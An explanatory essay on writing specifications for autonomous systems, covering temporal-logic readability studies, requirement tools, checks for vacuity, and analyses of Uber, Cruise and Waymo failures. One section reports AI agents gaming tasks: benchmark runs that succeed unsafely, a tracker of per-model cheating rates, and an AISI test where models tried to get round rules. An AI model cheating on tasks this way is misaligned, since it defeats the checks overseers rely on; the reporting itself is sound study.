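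The change resembles the choice regulators made with the careful and competent driver. A value still applies when the instructions don't cover a case. Suppose a user tells an agent to delete old files to free up space, and the agent finds the only copy of someone's thesis. A list of forbidden deletions might not include theses, but an agent that considers what the user values should stop and ask. Most people would agree that the agent failed if it deleted the thesis anyway, but they would agree much less often about whether it showed enough "care" if it deleted a folder of blurred holiday photographs.

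### Meeting the letter of the task

Systems also often achieve the stated goal in a way nobody wanted. In many robot benchmarks, a run counts as successful if the object ends up in the right place before time runs out. Fan and colleagues rechecked such runs for excessive force, disturbed objects, held objects tilted far enough to risk a spill, and similar faults. Fifteen systems had success rates above 90% on tabletop tasks, but 18–28% of their runs were unsafe. In simulated kitchens, 38–56% of the successful runs broke at least one safety condition.

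Some of these violations are minor, since pushing a neighbouring object by more than 5 millimetres counts as one. The conditions also need exceptions. For example, a robot must not tilt what it carries by more than 15 degrees, except when it has to slide a bottle into a wine rack. Fan and colleagues switch off the tilt condition for that entire task, so they could miss a dangerous tilt on the way to the rack.

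Software agents have the same problem. Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026 with results on how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

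The wide range suggests that cheating depends heavily on how developers train their models, and that developers can make it rare. But even a 0.8% rate means 8,000 cheating runs in a million. The rates also depend on the scenarios tested, so they do not show how often these models cheat in ordinary use.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a similar test with older models. The institute, AISI, gave five models cybersecurity tasks that required them to find hidden text by a set route. All five tried to get round the rules, and GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1%. AISI uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying intent to deceive.

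The test counted both shortcuts and actions that the rules explicitly prohibited. A monitor could in principle detect prohibited actions because they violate the specification, but an agent that takes a shortcut nobody ruled out may have met the specification exactly, and the fault then lies in what people wrote. Abeywickrama and colleagues give a medical example of such a shortcut, in which developers asked for software that would detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays accurately, and it achieved high accuracy by relying on irrelevant features of the images.

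### Coverage against a criterion

If a rule is written as a formula, an investigator can point to the step at which a car broke it. With a reward, the investigator can show only that the car earned a lower return than some other trace would have. With imitation, the investigator can measure how far the car's behaviour was from what people did, but someone has to decide how far is too far. Whether the car complied with a written value is a matter of judgement, on which readers differ.

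How much this matters depends on how often the unlisted situations arise. Suppose that in a million encounters with stopped school buses, 1,000 involve a broken-down bus whose driver waves the car past. A car that strictly obeys G (flashing → ¬passing) gets stuck all 1,000 times. A learned system might understand every one of those waves but mistake some other gesture for a wave in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary encounters. It would then pass about 100 buses illegally, perhaps with children crossing. Few people would accept those 100 illegal passes to avoid getting stuck 1,000 times, even though the learned system is right far more often than it is wrong.

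The errors would have to be much rarer, or the car would need another way to handle the wave. One option is to keep the formula as a hard limit and let the learned system request an exception from a remote operator. The car is already standing still, so waiting a minute for the answer does little harm. This would not help a car that has half a second to decide whether to swerve.

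## How can anyone tell that a specification says what was meant?

Keeping a formula as a hard limit helps only if the formula is right. The first two attempts at the school bus rule were wrong, although each looked like a fair translation of the law. Verification takes the specification as given, so it can't catch such mistakes. Validation has to catch them, which depends on people understanding what they have written.

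The lift rule quoted earlier shows how hard that can be. It comes from Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999), in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, and takes one sentence of English: between a call from a floor and the opening of the doors there, the lift may arrive at that floor at most twice. In LTL it becomes

```
G ((call ∧ F open) →
     ((¬atfloor ∧ ¬open) U (open ∨
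     ((atfloor ∧ ¬open) U (open ∨
     ((¬atfloor ∧ ¬open) U (open ∨
     ((atfloor ∧ ¬open) U (open ∨
     (¬atfloor U open))))))))))
```

Each line after the first is a stage. The lift is away from the floor, then at it, then away, then at it again, then away. The doors may open at any stage.

The formula also settles two questions that the English leaves unanswered, though few people would notice either point by looking at the formula. Because of "F open" in the first line, the rule applies only if the doors eventually open, so a lift that passes the floor a hundred times without ever opening its doors satisfies it. If the lift is already standing at the floor with its doors shut when the call comes, that counts as one of its two visits.

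Dwyer and colleagues proposed a catalogue of ready-made patterns, an idea the catalogue of robot missions later followed. An engineer picks one of eight patterns, such as "absence", "response" or "bounded existence" (something happens at most a set number of times), and one of five scopes, which fix the part of the trace where the pattern must hold. The lift rule is bounded existence with the scope "between call and open". With the scope "after call until open", the rule would also apply to a lift that never opens its doors. Of 555 specifications that the researchers collected from at least 35 sources, 92% fitted a pattern. A catalogue saves engineers from writing the nested "untils", but they still have to notice that "between" and "after ... until" differ.

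### Can people read a formula?

Researchers often recommend temporal logic on the grounds that people can read it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, found 25 papers that claimed this, none of which had tested it on anyone. They then tested it themselves by showing participants a small grid map and a specification in signal temporal logic (STL). Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win a game of capture the flag. If not, they had to say whether some permitted plan would lose or whether no plan could satisfy the specification.

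Sixty-two people judged 30 cases each and got 45% right on average. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid", so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped once they found one winning plan, although the question was about all plans.

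Accuracy was no better when the researchers translated the formula into English or drew it as a decision tree, so unfamiliar symbols were not the main obstacle. The 13 participants who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but they were as confident when wrong as when right.

In a follow-up, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried a remedy from teaching. Before answering, some participants had to draw routes that satisfied the specification, and for some of these a program checked each route:

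| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answered without drawing routes | 62% |
| Drew routes, no feedback | 66% |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% |

The differences were not statistically significant. The overall figure of 65% is less of an improvement on 45% than it looks, because these participants chose between two answers instead of three. Participants in both studies had only a short tutorial and little at stake, so an engineer certifying a real drone would probably do better, but the specifications were also far simpler than a real drone's.

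Writing formulas is harder still than reading them. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began their work after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL at a talk and nobody in the audience, some of whom knew the logic, pointed it out. They surveyed students on a logic course and researchers who had used LTL before:

| Group | Wrong when putting LTL into English | Wrong when putting English into LTL |
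|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

Many of the mistakes fell into a few types:

- *Leaving out "always".* For "whenever x happens, y holds from then on", people wrote G (x → y) when they needed G (x → G y).
- *Letting "until" wait forever.* People thought that x U y was true even if y never came.
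- *Making "until" switch something off.* People thought that x had to stop when y began.
- *Expecting "eventually" to mean the first time.* People thought that F G red required the light to stay on from the first moment it came on.

English encourages the third mistake. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, compare a robot that won't leave its dock until its battery is full with one whose motor is on until it reaches its destination. Nobody expects the first robot to leave the moment it is charged, but most people expect the second robot's motor to stop when it arrives. The operator U fits the first robot but is too weak for the second, because it doesn't require the motor to stop.

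Even specialists can misread a formula. Some students wrote (G red) U ¬red for a light that stays on and then goes off. Greenman and colleagues call this formula impossible to satisfy, but any trace in which the light is off at the first step satisfies it, because the first part of an "until" formula doesn't have to hold if the second part is true from the start.

A later study, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024), confirmed the pattern with more than 3,000 answers. It also covered a version of LTL for traces that end, as every recording does. Novices got 66% of the formulas wrong after reading a textbook chapter, and 63% of a harder set of questions wrong after a lecture. Respondents from a research symposium on the finite version got about a third wrong, though fewer than half claimed to know that version well.

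### Stricter English

If logic is hard to write, engineers can instead restrict the English. Alistair Mavin and colleagues at the engine maker Rolls-Royce introduced the best-known method, EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax), in 2009. It has five basic templates, shown here with invented requirements for a survey drone:

| Template | Example |
|---|---|
| The system shall ... | The drone shall stay below 120 metres. |
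| While (a state lasts) ... | While the battery is low, the drone shall not climb. |
| When (an event happens) ... | When the operator presses "home", the drone shall head for base. |
| If (something goes wrong), then ... | If the radio link fails, then the drone shall head for base. |
| Where (a feature is fitted) ... | Where the drone has a parachute, it shall test it before take-off. |

Anyone can learn these in an hour, and they make it harder to leave out the trigger. But the result is still English, which a computer can't check against a trace.

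NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) goes further and turns restricted English into temporal logic. Suppose that an engineer starts with "If the battery gets low during a survey, the drone must head home promptly". FRET asks for the requirement in fields:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | In survey mode |
| Condition | when the battery is below 20% |
| Component | the drone |
| Timing | within 10 seconds |
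| Response | heads for base |

The timing field requires the engineer to decide what "promptly" means. Leaving it blank is risky, because FRET then assumes "eventually", and the drone may carry on for an hour.

The condition hides a less obvious choice. "When the battery is below 20%" might refer to the moment the charge drops below that level or to every moment it stays there. Let *onset* be true at any step where the drone is in survey mode with a low battery and was not at the step before. The two readings are then, in simplified form:

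G (onset → F[0,10] heading-home)

G ((survey ∧ low) → F[0,10] heading-home)

Suppose the charge drops below 20% at second 0. The drone turns for home at second 4, but resumes surveying at second 7 and continues until it crashes. This satisfies the first formula, because the drone headed for base within 10 seconds of the drop. It violates the second, because from second 7 the battery is still low and the drone never turns back. In FRET, "when" has the first meaning, so an engineer who wants the second must write the requirement differently. FRET's formula is longer than the one above because it also covers the start of the trace and the end of survey mode. The tool explains each requirement in words and a diagram, and lets the engineer try out traces.

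The same ambiguity turned up in Greenman and colleagues' first survey. They meant "Blue will turn on" to be true if the light was already on, but some respondents quite reasonably wrote formulas that required a change from off to on.

In 2022 Marie Farrell, Matt Luckcuck and colleagues described using FRET for the control software of an aircraft engine. An industrial partner supplied 14 requirements in English, which the team turned into 42 in FRET's language, 14 that followed the original wording and 28 that were more detailed. One of the originals required the controller to meet its "control objectives" under sensor faults. Before filling in FRET's fields, the team had to establish what those objectives were and what counted as a fault, such as a missing reading or one too far from its normal value. Most of the benefit came from working through these questions. An engineer who enters "control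 objectives" as the response without defining it still gets a valid formula, but one as vague as the original requirement.

### From English to logic by machine

Language models can write the formula directly from ordinary English. *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* (Danso, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 306 sentences based on the *Little Tricky Logic* survey and 141 from textbooks, each with a reference formula. Because formulas that look different can mean the same thing, as ¬F ¬x and G x do, a model checker tested whether every trace that satisfies the language model's formula also satisfies the reference, and the reverse. If both hold, the formulas are equivalent. If only the first holds, the language model's formula is too strict and forbids some acceptable behaviour. If only the second holds, it is too lax, which is usually worse for a safety rule.

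On average, 24% of the answers were equivalent to the reference, and only about half were well-formed. The best models reached just over 61% when they built the formula as a data structure in Python, a programming language they know well. If the sentences were equally hard, that would put them between the students and the researchers in the 2022 survey. Models most often gave operators the wrong scope or nesting, and sometimes swapped "always" and "eventually", errors that a syntax check does not detect.

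The averages include GPT-3.5, and the newest model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, dates from 2025, so current models almost certainly make far fewer mistakes of this kind.

Even a perfect translator would leave two problems. First, the test needs a reference formula. Nobody on a real project has one, which is why they need the translation, so a model's score shows how often it is right in general but not whether its formula for the drone is right. Second, some sentences have no single correct translation. Skill in logic cannot establish whether the person who wrote "when the battery is below 20%" meant the moment of the drop or the whole time afterwards. A model may output a clarifying question, or it may output a formula for one reading with no sign that there was another, and the formula will look equally convincing either way.

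### Checks that need no reference

Computers can test a specification for some faults without information about what its author meant. The simplest is a consistency test, which checks whether any trace satisfies all the requirements at once. If none does, the specification is useless, and, as van Lamsweerde warned, anything can be deduced from it.

Passing this test means less than it seems to. Suppose that the drone must not climb while its battery is low, and must climb within 2 seconds when it meets an obstacle:

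G (low → ¬climbing)

G (obstacle → F[0,2] climbing)

The two rules are consistent, because a flight without obstacles satisfies both. But if the drone meets an obstacle while its battery is low and stays low, the rules leave it no permitted action. To find this problem, a tool has to search for situations from which every continuation breaks a rule, as the tools for social and ethical rules do, or test whether the specification is realisable.

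Another check looks for vacuity. A rule is satisfied vacuously if it holds only because its condition never arises. Suppose that a model checker confirms that a car obeys G (flashing → ¬passing), but the engineer forgot to put any school buses in the model. The result is correct and worthless. To detect this, the tool replaces the second part of the rule with something impossible:

G (flashing → false)

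This formula is true only if the lights never flash, so if it also passes, the first result was vacuous. Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported in 1997 that about 20% of formulas typically passed vacuously in the first checks of a new hardware design. Checks against recordings can also pass vacuously. Three of the German motorway rules scored 100% only because no driver in the recordings faced the situation they cover.

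Someone has to interpret the warning. If the drone's software leaves survey mode at 25% charge, the rule about a battery below 20% in survey mode never applies. The earlier switch may make the rule unnecessary, or someone may have mistyped one of the two numbers.

### Judging examples

People who struggle with formulas may still know at once whether a particular flight is acceptable, so some tools generate example traces. *STL Debugger* plots signals that satisfy a formula so that the formula's author can look for any that should not satisfy it. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes how researchers used the tool to correct their own formulas for dangerous traffic situations, and recommends it even to people with a background in logic.

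A single formula has endless examples, most of them uninformative. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, choose examples more cleverly. Their tool, PICK, starts with several candidate formulas, for instance from a language model, and looks for traces on which the candidates disagree. Take the sentence "The red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first", with two candidates from the *Eventually, Understanding* slides:

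| Light at steps 1, 2, 3 (then off for good) | red ∧ F G ¬red | ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red) |
|---|---|---|
| on, off, off | satisfied | satisfied |
| off, on, off | violated | satisfied |
| on, on, off | satisfied | violated |

The first trace doesn't distinguish the two candidates, because both allow it. Anyone who accepts the second trace and rejects the third has chosen the right-hand formula without having to read it. PICK drops a candidate only after two judgements against it, so one careless click isn't enough to eliminate it. If PICK drops every candidate, the user learns that either the candidates or their own idea of the rule needs revising.

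The clearest evidence comes from regular expressions, patterns that define permitted strings of text. Fifty people chose from a list of candidates, and two other groups of 50 judged examples, one with the list in view and one without. In one task, all the candidate patterns for valid dates were wrong. Only 26% of those who chose from the list realised this, compared with 70% and 66% of those who judged examples. Judging examples helped less, or not measurably, on two easier tasks. With LTL, people who had essentially never seen the logic did as well as trained participants in the earlier surveys. They needed a median of 8 judgements to choose among three candidates and 13 to choose among nine.

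At ten judgements per rule, the roughly 200 traffic rules of Massachusetts would take 2,000 judgements, or only about a week's work at one a minute. But those judgements would cover each rule separately, not how the rules combine. A wrong reading may also go unnoticed if every candidate shares it. For example, if every candidate for the drone rule treats "when" as the moment of the drop, nothing would lead PICK to show the flight in which the drone turns back to its survey.

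None of these methods can find a requirement that nobody thought of. Suppose the drone's specification has nothing about people standing on the landing pad. Its rules can be consistent, free of vacuity and faithful to the English, and the drone may still land on someone. Example traces don't help much, because they show only the quantities the specification mentions, here the mode, the battery and the heading, so a user checking them wouldn't see the person. An animated landing might prompt somebody to ask what is underneath, and the "If" template in EARS at least reminds engineers to ask what could go wrong, but someone still has to know that people walk across landing pads.

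## What was missing from the specification when deployed systems failed?

An Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 was poorly prepared for people crossing the road away from marked crossings, even though everyone knows they do this. Reports on such accidents describe both what happened and what the software was designed to do. Investigators rarely discuss specifications directly, so any claim about what was missing from one is partly inferred from their findings.

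### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system was following a test route in Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing. The car's human operator was looking down towards her phone. The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and she died.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the driving software's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software put each object into a class, gave it a goal typical of that class, and combined the goal with a record of the object's past positions. For example, a vehicle in a lane had the goal of driving along it. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as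 stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored its earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |

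The software kept discarding the woman's successive positions, which led across the road towards the car's lane. Fortune (2019) quoted an earlier finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to the more precise final report, the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing. It could still predict that they would cross if it continuously classified them as pedestrians, but it never classified this woman as one.

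The braking rules were also flawed. Uber defined an emergency as any situation requiring deceleration above 7 m/s², or an increase in deceleration of more than 5 m/s² per second. Uber worried about false alarms, so in an emergency the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If it could still avoid a collision within both limits after that second, it braked as hard as they allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

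By definition, an emergency already required more braking than the limits allowed, and after a second without braking it would require even more. Therefore, unless the hazard moved away or the operator stepped in, the software would not brake hard in an emergency.

The car had time for an ordinary stop. Within its braking limits, it needed about 42 metres to stop from 20 m/s, a distance it covered in 2.1 seconds at that speed. It first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction at any time in the next 3.5 seconds would have been early enough, ignoring delays in the computer and brakes.

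The NTSB nevertheless named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. In Jackson's terms, the design relied on an environment assumption that the operator would notice a hazard and brake. An attentive operator would probably have had time to do so. But people who supervise automation tend to stop paying attention, and the NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk.

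After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even if braking can only make a collision less severe. Uber also kept Volvo's automatic emergency braking available while Uber's system was driving.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres). She survived.

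Cruise commissioned two investigations, from a law firm and the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their findings. The car was trying to reach a minimal risk condition, but it had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Carrier Management (2024) reports that Exponent found the car was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was. These errors led the car to continue when it should have made an emergency stop.

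On this account, Cruise had a suitable rule, but the car failed to detect that it applied. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so this is the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 covers.

Koopman thinks the design was at fault too. The car had recently been tracking a pedestrian, lost her, and then hit something. Her legs stayed in view of one of its cameras throughout. He argues that the car should at least have needed approval from Cruise's remote staff before moving again.

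His argument can be put as a choice between two rules:

- After a collision, pull over unless you detect a person under the car.
- After a collision, stay still unless you have good evidence that nobody is under the car.

The two rules give the same result when the sensors work. When the car can't detect what is underneath it, it moves under the first rule and stays still under the second. The second rule would leave more cars stopped in traffic after minor bumps, and Cruise's cars had already caused friction with the city by blocking roads and getting in the way of emergency services. The second rule is still better, because blocking a lane does much less harm than dragging someone along the road.

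Koopman also notes that, seconds before the crash, the Cruise car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was walking across its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane in time. Koopman considers this a possible violation of California law, which says drivers approaching someone on a crossing must slow down or take other action as necessary to protect them. A simple formula against accelerating towards an occupied crossing would have caught this acceleration.

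The woman then stopped in the next lane. The Cruise car predicted paths for her and the other vehicle that were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for that possibility. This looks like a missing case, since a careful driver who sees someone about to be hit in the next lane will usually brake. The Cruise car could have avoided hitting her by braking when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact.

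Cruise suspended its driverless service. In November 2023 it recalled 950 cars and changed their software so they would stay still after a crash like this one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Waymo and school buses

In September 2025 some of Waymo's cars, after stopping for school buses, began to drive on while the buses' lights were still flashing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, describes a feature that kept the cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way.

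Making way for a bus is usually right, for example when the bus is trying to pull out, but it is wrong while children are getting on or off. The software therefore had two reasonable rules and gave priority to the wrong one in this situation.

The feature already existed, but the behaviour appeared only after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The software then determined more often that a car was in the way. The wrong order of priority may have been there for some time without affecting how the cars drove until another part of the software changed. Someone reviewing the rules might have found it earlier by asking what a car should do when it is both blocking a bus and required to stop for it.

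Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, so that making way no longer took priority over staying stopped. It filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

The incidents continued. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a fix worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025. The query covered 2,895 cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). It was still open in early December.

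Incidents continued after the fix, so it did not solve the whole problem, but it may have made them rarer. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the fix was almost a year, so most incidents could fall after the fix even if their rate had dropped. Neither Waymo nor NHTSA has published the cause of the later incidents, so it would be premature to call them specification errors.

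NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a failure on a street in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for an oncoming school bus and sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", although the bus had its red lights on and its stop arms out. The car then drove past the bus.

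In this incident the car evidently had the rule, stopped, and sent a sensible question to a remote operator, who gave the wrong answer. Five human drivers also passed the same bus. Relying on a remote operator adds the assumption that the operator sees the scene correctly. A safer design could ask a second person when the operator answers "No" but the car's own detector still reports flashing lights.

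### Waymo on freeways

In April 2026, months before California intervened, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that its cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first is a fault in the car's priorities, such as swerving between cones to avoid a slow lorry. The second prevents the car from applying any rule about closures, because it doesn't recognise the cones as a closure. By 29 June, Waymo had addressed both faults in all its driverless cars with software that recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight, and slowed the car when it detected a possible zone.

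The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo said these caused no collisions or injuries. On 10 November, a Waymo car tried to overtake highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

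California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems.

By 30 November Waymo had issued two more recalls, which together appear to cover its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns closed lanes, and Waymo's only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled them to, a fault Waymo had fixed before it filed the recall.

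The published facts don't show why the car tried to pass the patrol cars. Police hold back traffic by driving slowly across several lanes, and a car that treats each patrol car as an ordinary slow vehicle will try to pass. Waymo's rules may not have covered this manoeuvre, or they may have covered it and the car failed to recognise it. Signals from police are easy to leave out of a specification. The Munich junction rules, for example, don't cover them.

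### Four kinds of gap

The failures suggest four kinds of gap, each with its own remedy:

| Gap | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A missing case | Uber's software had no crossing goal for pedestrians away from a crossing | Add the case |
| A correct rule in the wrong context | Waymo's cars made way for a bus that was loading children | Restrict the rule or change its priority |
| A known rule, not perceived as relevant or not carried out | Cruise's car mistook a run-over for a side impact | Improve detection, or choose a safer default when in doubt |
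| A change in the world | A lane that is open on the map has closed or flooded | Check the assumption while driving, or narrow the operational design domain |

Choosing the wrong remedy wastes effort. A better school bus detector would not have prevented the incidents that led to the 2025 recall, because the cars had already recognised the bus and begun to stop. A new rule against entering closed lanes would not help a car that fails to detect the cones.

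Flooding shows how the fourth gap can overlap with the others. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be impassable and drove on at a lower speed. The car had noticed the change in the road, but slowing down was too weak a response. Waymo's interim remedy was to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This is quick to do but, unlike a ban on freeways, it depends on predicting where floods will occur.

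Some failures fit more than one row. If Cruise's collision detector counts as part of the environment, the specification relied on a false assumption about it, but if it counts as part of the machine, the machine failed to meet its specification. These well-documented failures are too few to show how common each kind of gap is.

Simon Burton, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues gave the broader problem a name in *Mind the gaps* (2020). They call the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states the "semantic gap", and trace it to three sources:

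- The environment is complex and unpredictable, as with the closed lanes.
- The system itself is complex and unpredictable. Waymo's engineers changed how the cars made predictions, and a feature for making way began to misfire.
- People hand over decisions that they used to make themselves. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would not have driven on after hitting the woman without first finding out what had happened, but Cruise's engineers had to specify when the car should stay still.

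The term fits the first two rows of the table best. In the third row, the car fails even though the written rule may match what people intended.

### Systems that change and systems in groups

These cases involve single vehicles whose software changed only when engineers released a new version. Waymo could trace the school bus fault to the release of 20 August because it knew which software each car was running and when that software had changed. A system that keeps learning after approval has no release dates to check. If every drone in a fleet adapts to the wind where it flies, each may soon be running a different version that the regulator has not tested.

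A specification for a system whose function changes over time has to state what may change as well as what must stay the same. For example, a drone might be free to adjust how it steers into a gust, as long as it never tilts by more than 30 degrees and always keeps enough charge to get home. Those limits are easier to specify than how much worse the drone may perform while it is learning, or how much it can change before someone should test it again. A University of Bristol project is developing ways to specify and monitor such systems, and is trying them on soft robots, swarms and drones.

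In a swarm, many simple robots act together without central control. Abeywickrama and colleagues explain that engineers can specify each robot in the usual way, but the swarm's performance depends on behaviour that emerges as the robots interact with one another and their surroundings. Alan Winfield and colleagues explored this problem in 2005, using temporal logic to specify the behaviour of a simple swarm whose robots stay in radio contact.

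Suppose six search robots must be able to pass messages to one another, directly or through other robots. An engineer gives each robot the rule "always stay in radio range of at least two others". The robots can still split into two groups of three that are out of range of each other. Every robot then obeys its rule, but a message from one group can't reach the other.

Raising the number to three prevents a split among six robots, because each group would need at least four members. Eight robots can still split into two groups of four. Ruling out a split in a swarm of 100 this way would require each robot to stay in range of 50 others, so the swarm could hardly spread out to search. The engineer needs a requirement on the whole swarm, such as G *connected*, but no single robot can tell from its own neighbours whether that requirement holds.

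## How does the form of a specification decide what can be proved, tested or monitored?

An observer who knows where every robot in a swarm is can check whether the swarm is connected, although no robot can check this alone. The evidence people can collect for a requirement depends on the data they have and on the form in which they write it. Engineers can write the school bus rule in at least five forms:

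| Form | School bus version | Evidence it permits | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal sentence | Stop for a school bus with flashing lights and stay stopped until they go out | The judgement of an examiner, a police officer or a court | A citation, which the company can contest |
| Temporal formula | G (flashing → ¬passing) | Proof on a model, searches in simulation, a check of any trace | A definite step at which the car passes |
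| Statistical target | At most one illegal pass in 10,000 encounters | Counts from tests or from service | A rate above the limit |
| Reward | Lose 100 points for passing and 0.01 for each second of delay | Average return in simulation | A lower return than another system earns |
| Set of examples | 5,000 recordings of good drivers at school buses | Agreement with recordings kept back from training | A difference from the drivers, which someone must judge |

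The same event can be acceptable under one form and a violation under another. Suppose the lights come on when the car is already level with the bus's rear bumper, and the car carries on. A court might well excuse this. The car violates the formula if *passing* includes continuing past a bus it is already alongside. The pass uses up part of the allowance under the statistical target, and the car loses 100 points under the reward. Most good drivers would probably have carried on too, so the car did nothing wrong when judged by the examples.

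Engineers can also combine forms of specification. A target of one illegal pass in 10,000 is of little use until someone defines an illegal pass, which they can do with a formula.

### Covering every case in a model

Each way of checking a system needs something different from the specification:

| Technique | What it needs | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | A finite model and a formula | No run of the model violates the formula |
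| Reachability analysis | Equations of motion, limits on disturbances, an unsafe set | No permitted disturbance takes the model into the unsafe set within a set time |
| Theorem proving | A model and an invariant | The model never breaks the invariant |
| Falsification | A simulator and a formula with a robustness value | The search found no violation |
| Statistical testing | An event that testers can count, and a fair sample | The event is probably rarer than a stated rate |

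For model checking, an engineer could divide the last 60 metres before the bus into 1-metre cells and allow 14 whole-number speeds, from 0 to 13 m/s. With three software modes and lights that are on or off, the model has 60 × 14 × 3 × 2 = 5,040 states. A computer can search these almost instantly, and it would find the case in which the lights come on when the car is 15 metres away. In 1990 Jerry Burch and colleagues checked a much larger model, a circuit design with more than 10^20 states, by storing sets of states compactly instead of listing each state.

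In a recent example, Calinescu and colleagues' tool found a call for help in a care robot design that came a minute too late. Such a design model treats a fall as an event the robot notices, so it leaves out falls the robot misses.

The school bus grid also leaves out the values between its points. A car doing 12.6 m/s has to count as doing 12 or 13, and an engineer who rounds down may prove that a car stops in time when it doesn't. Sogokon and colleagues explain that nobody can in practice compute the exact set of states that a continuous system can reach. A sound method must therefore use a slightly larger set.

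Reachability analysis computes such a set from the equations of motion. Suppose the detector reports flashing lights at 34 metres. The car's speed is 13 m/s, give or take 0.5, and its brakes slow it by between 4 and 6 metres per second every second. After the usual half-second delay, the shortest and longest stopping distances are

12.5 × 0.5 + 12.5² / 12 ≈ 19.3 metres

13.5 × 0.5 + 13.5² / 8 ≈ 29.5 metres

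The unsafe set starts after 28 metres, where children may be crossing. The car could end up 1.5 metres inside it, so the check fails. The earlier calculation passed because it used a maximum speed of 13 m/s.

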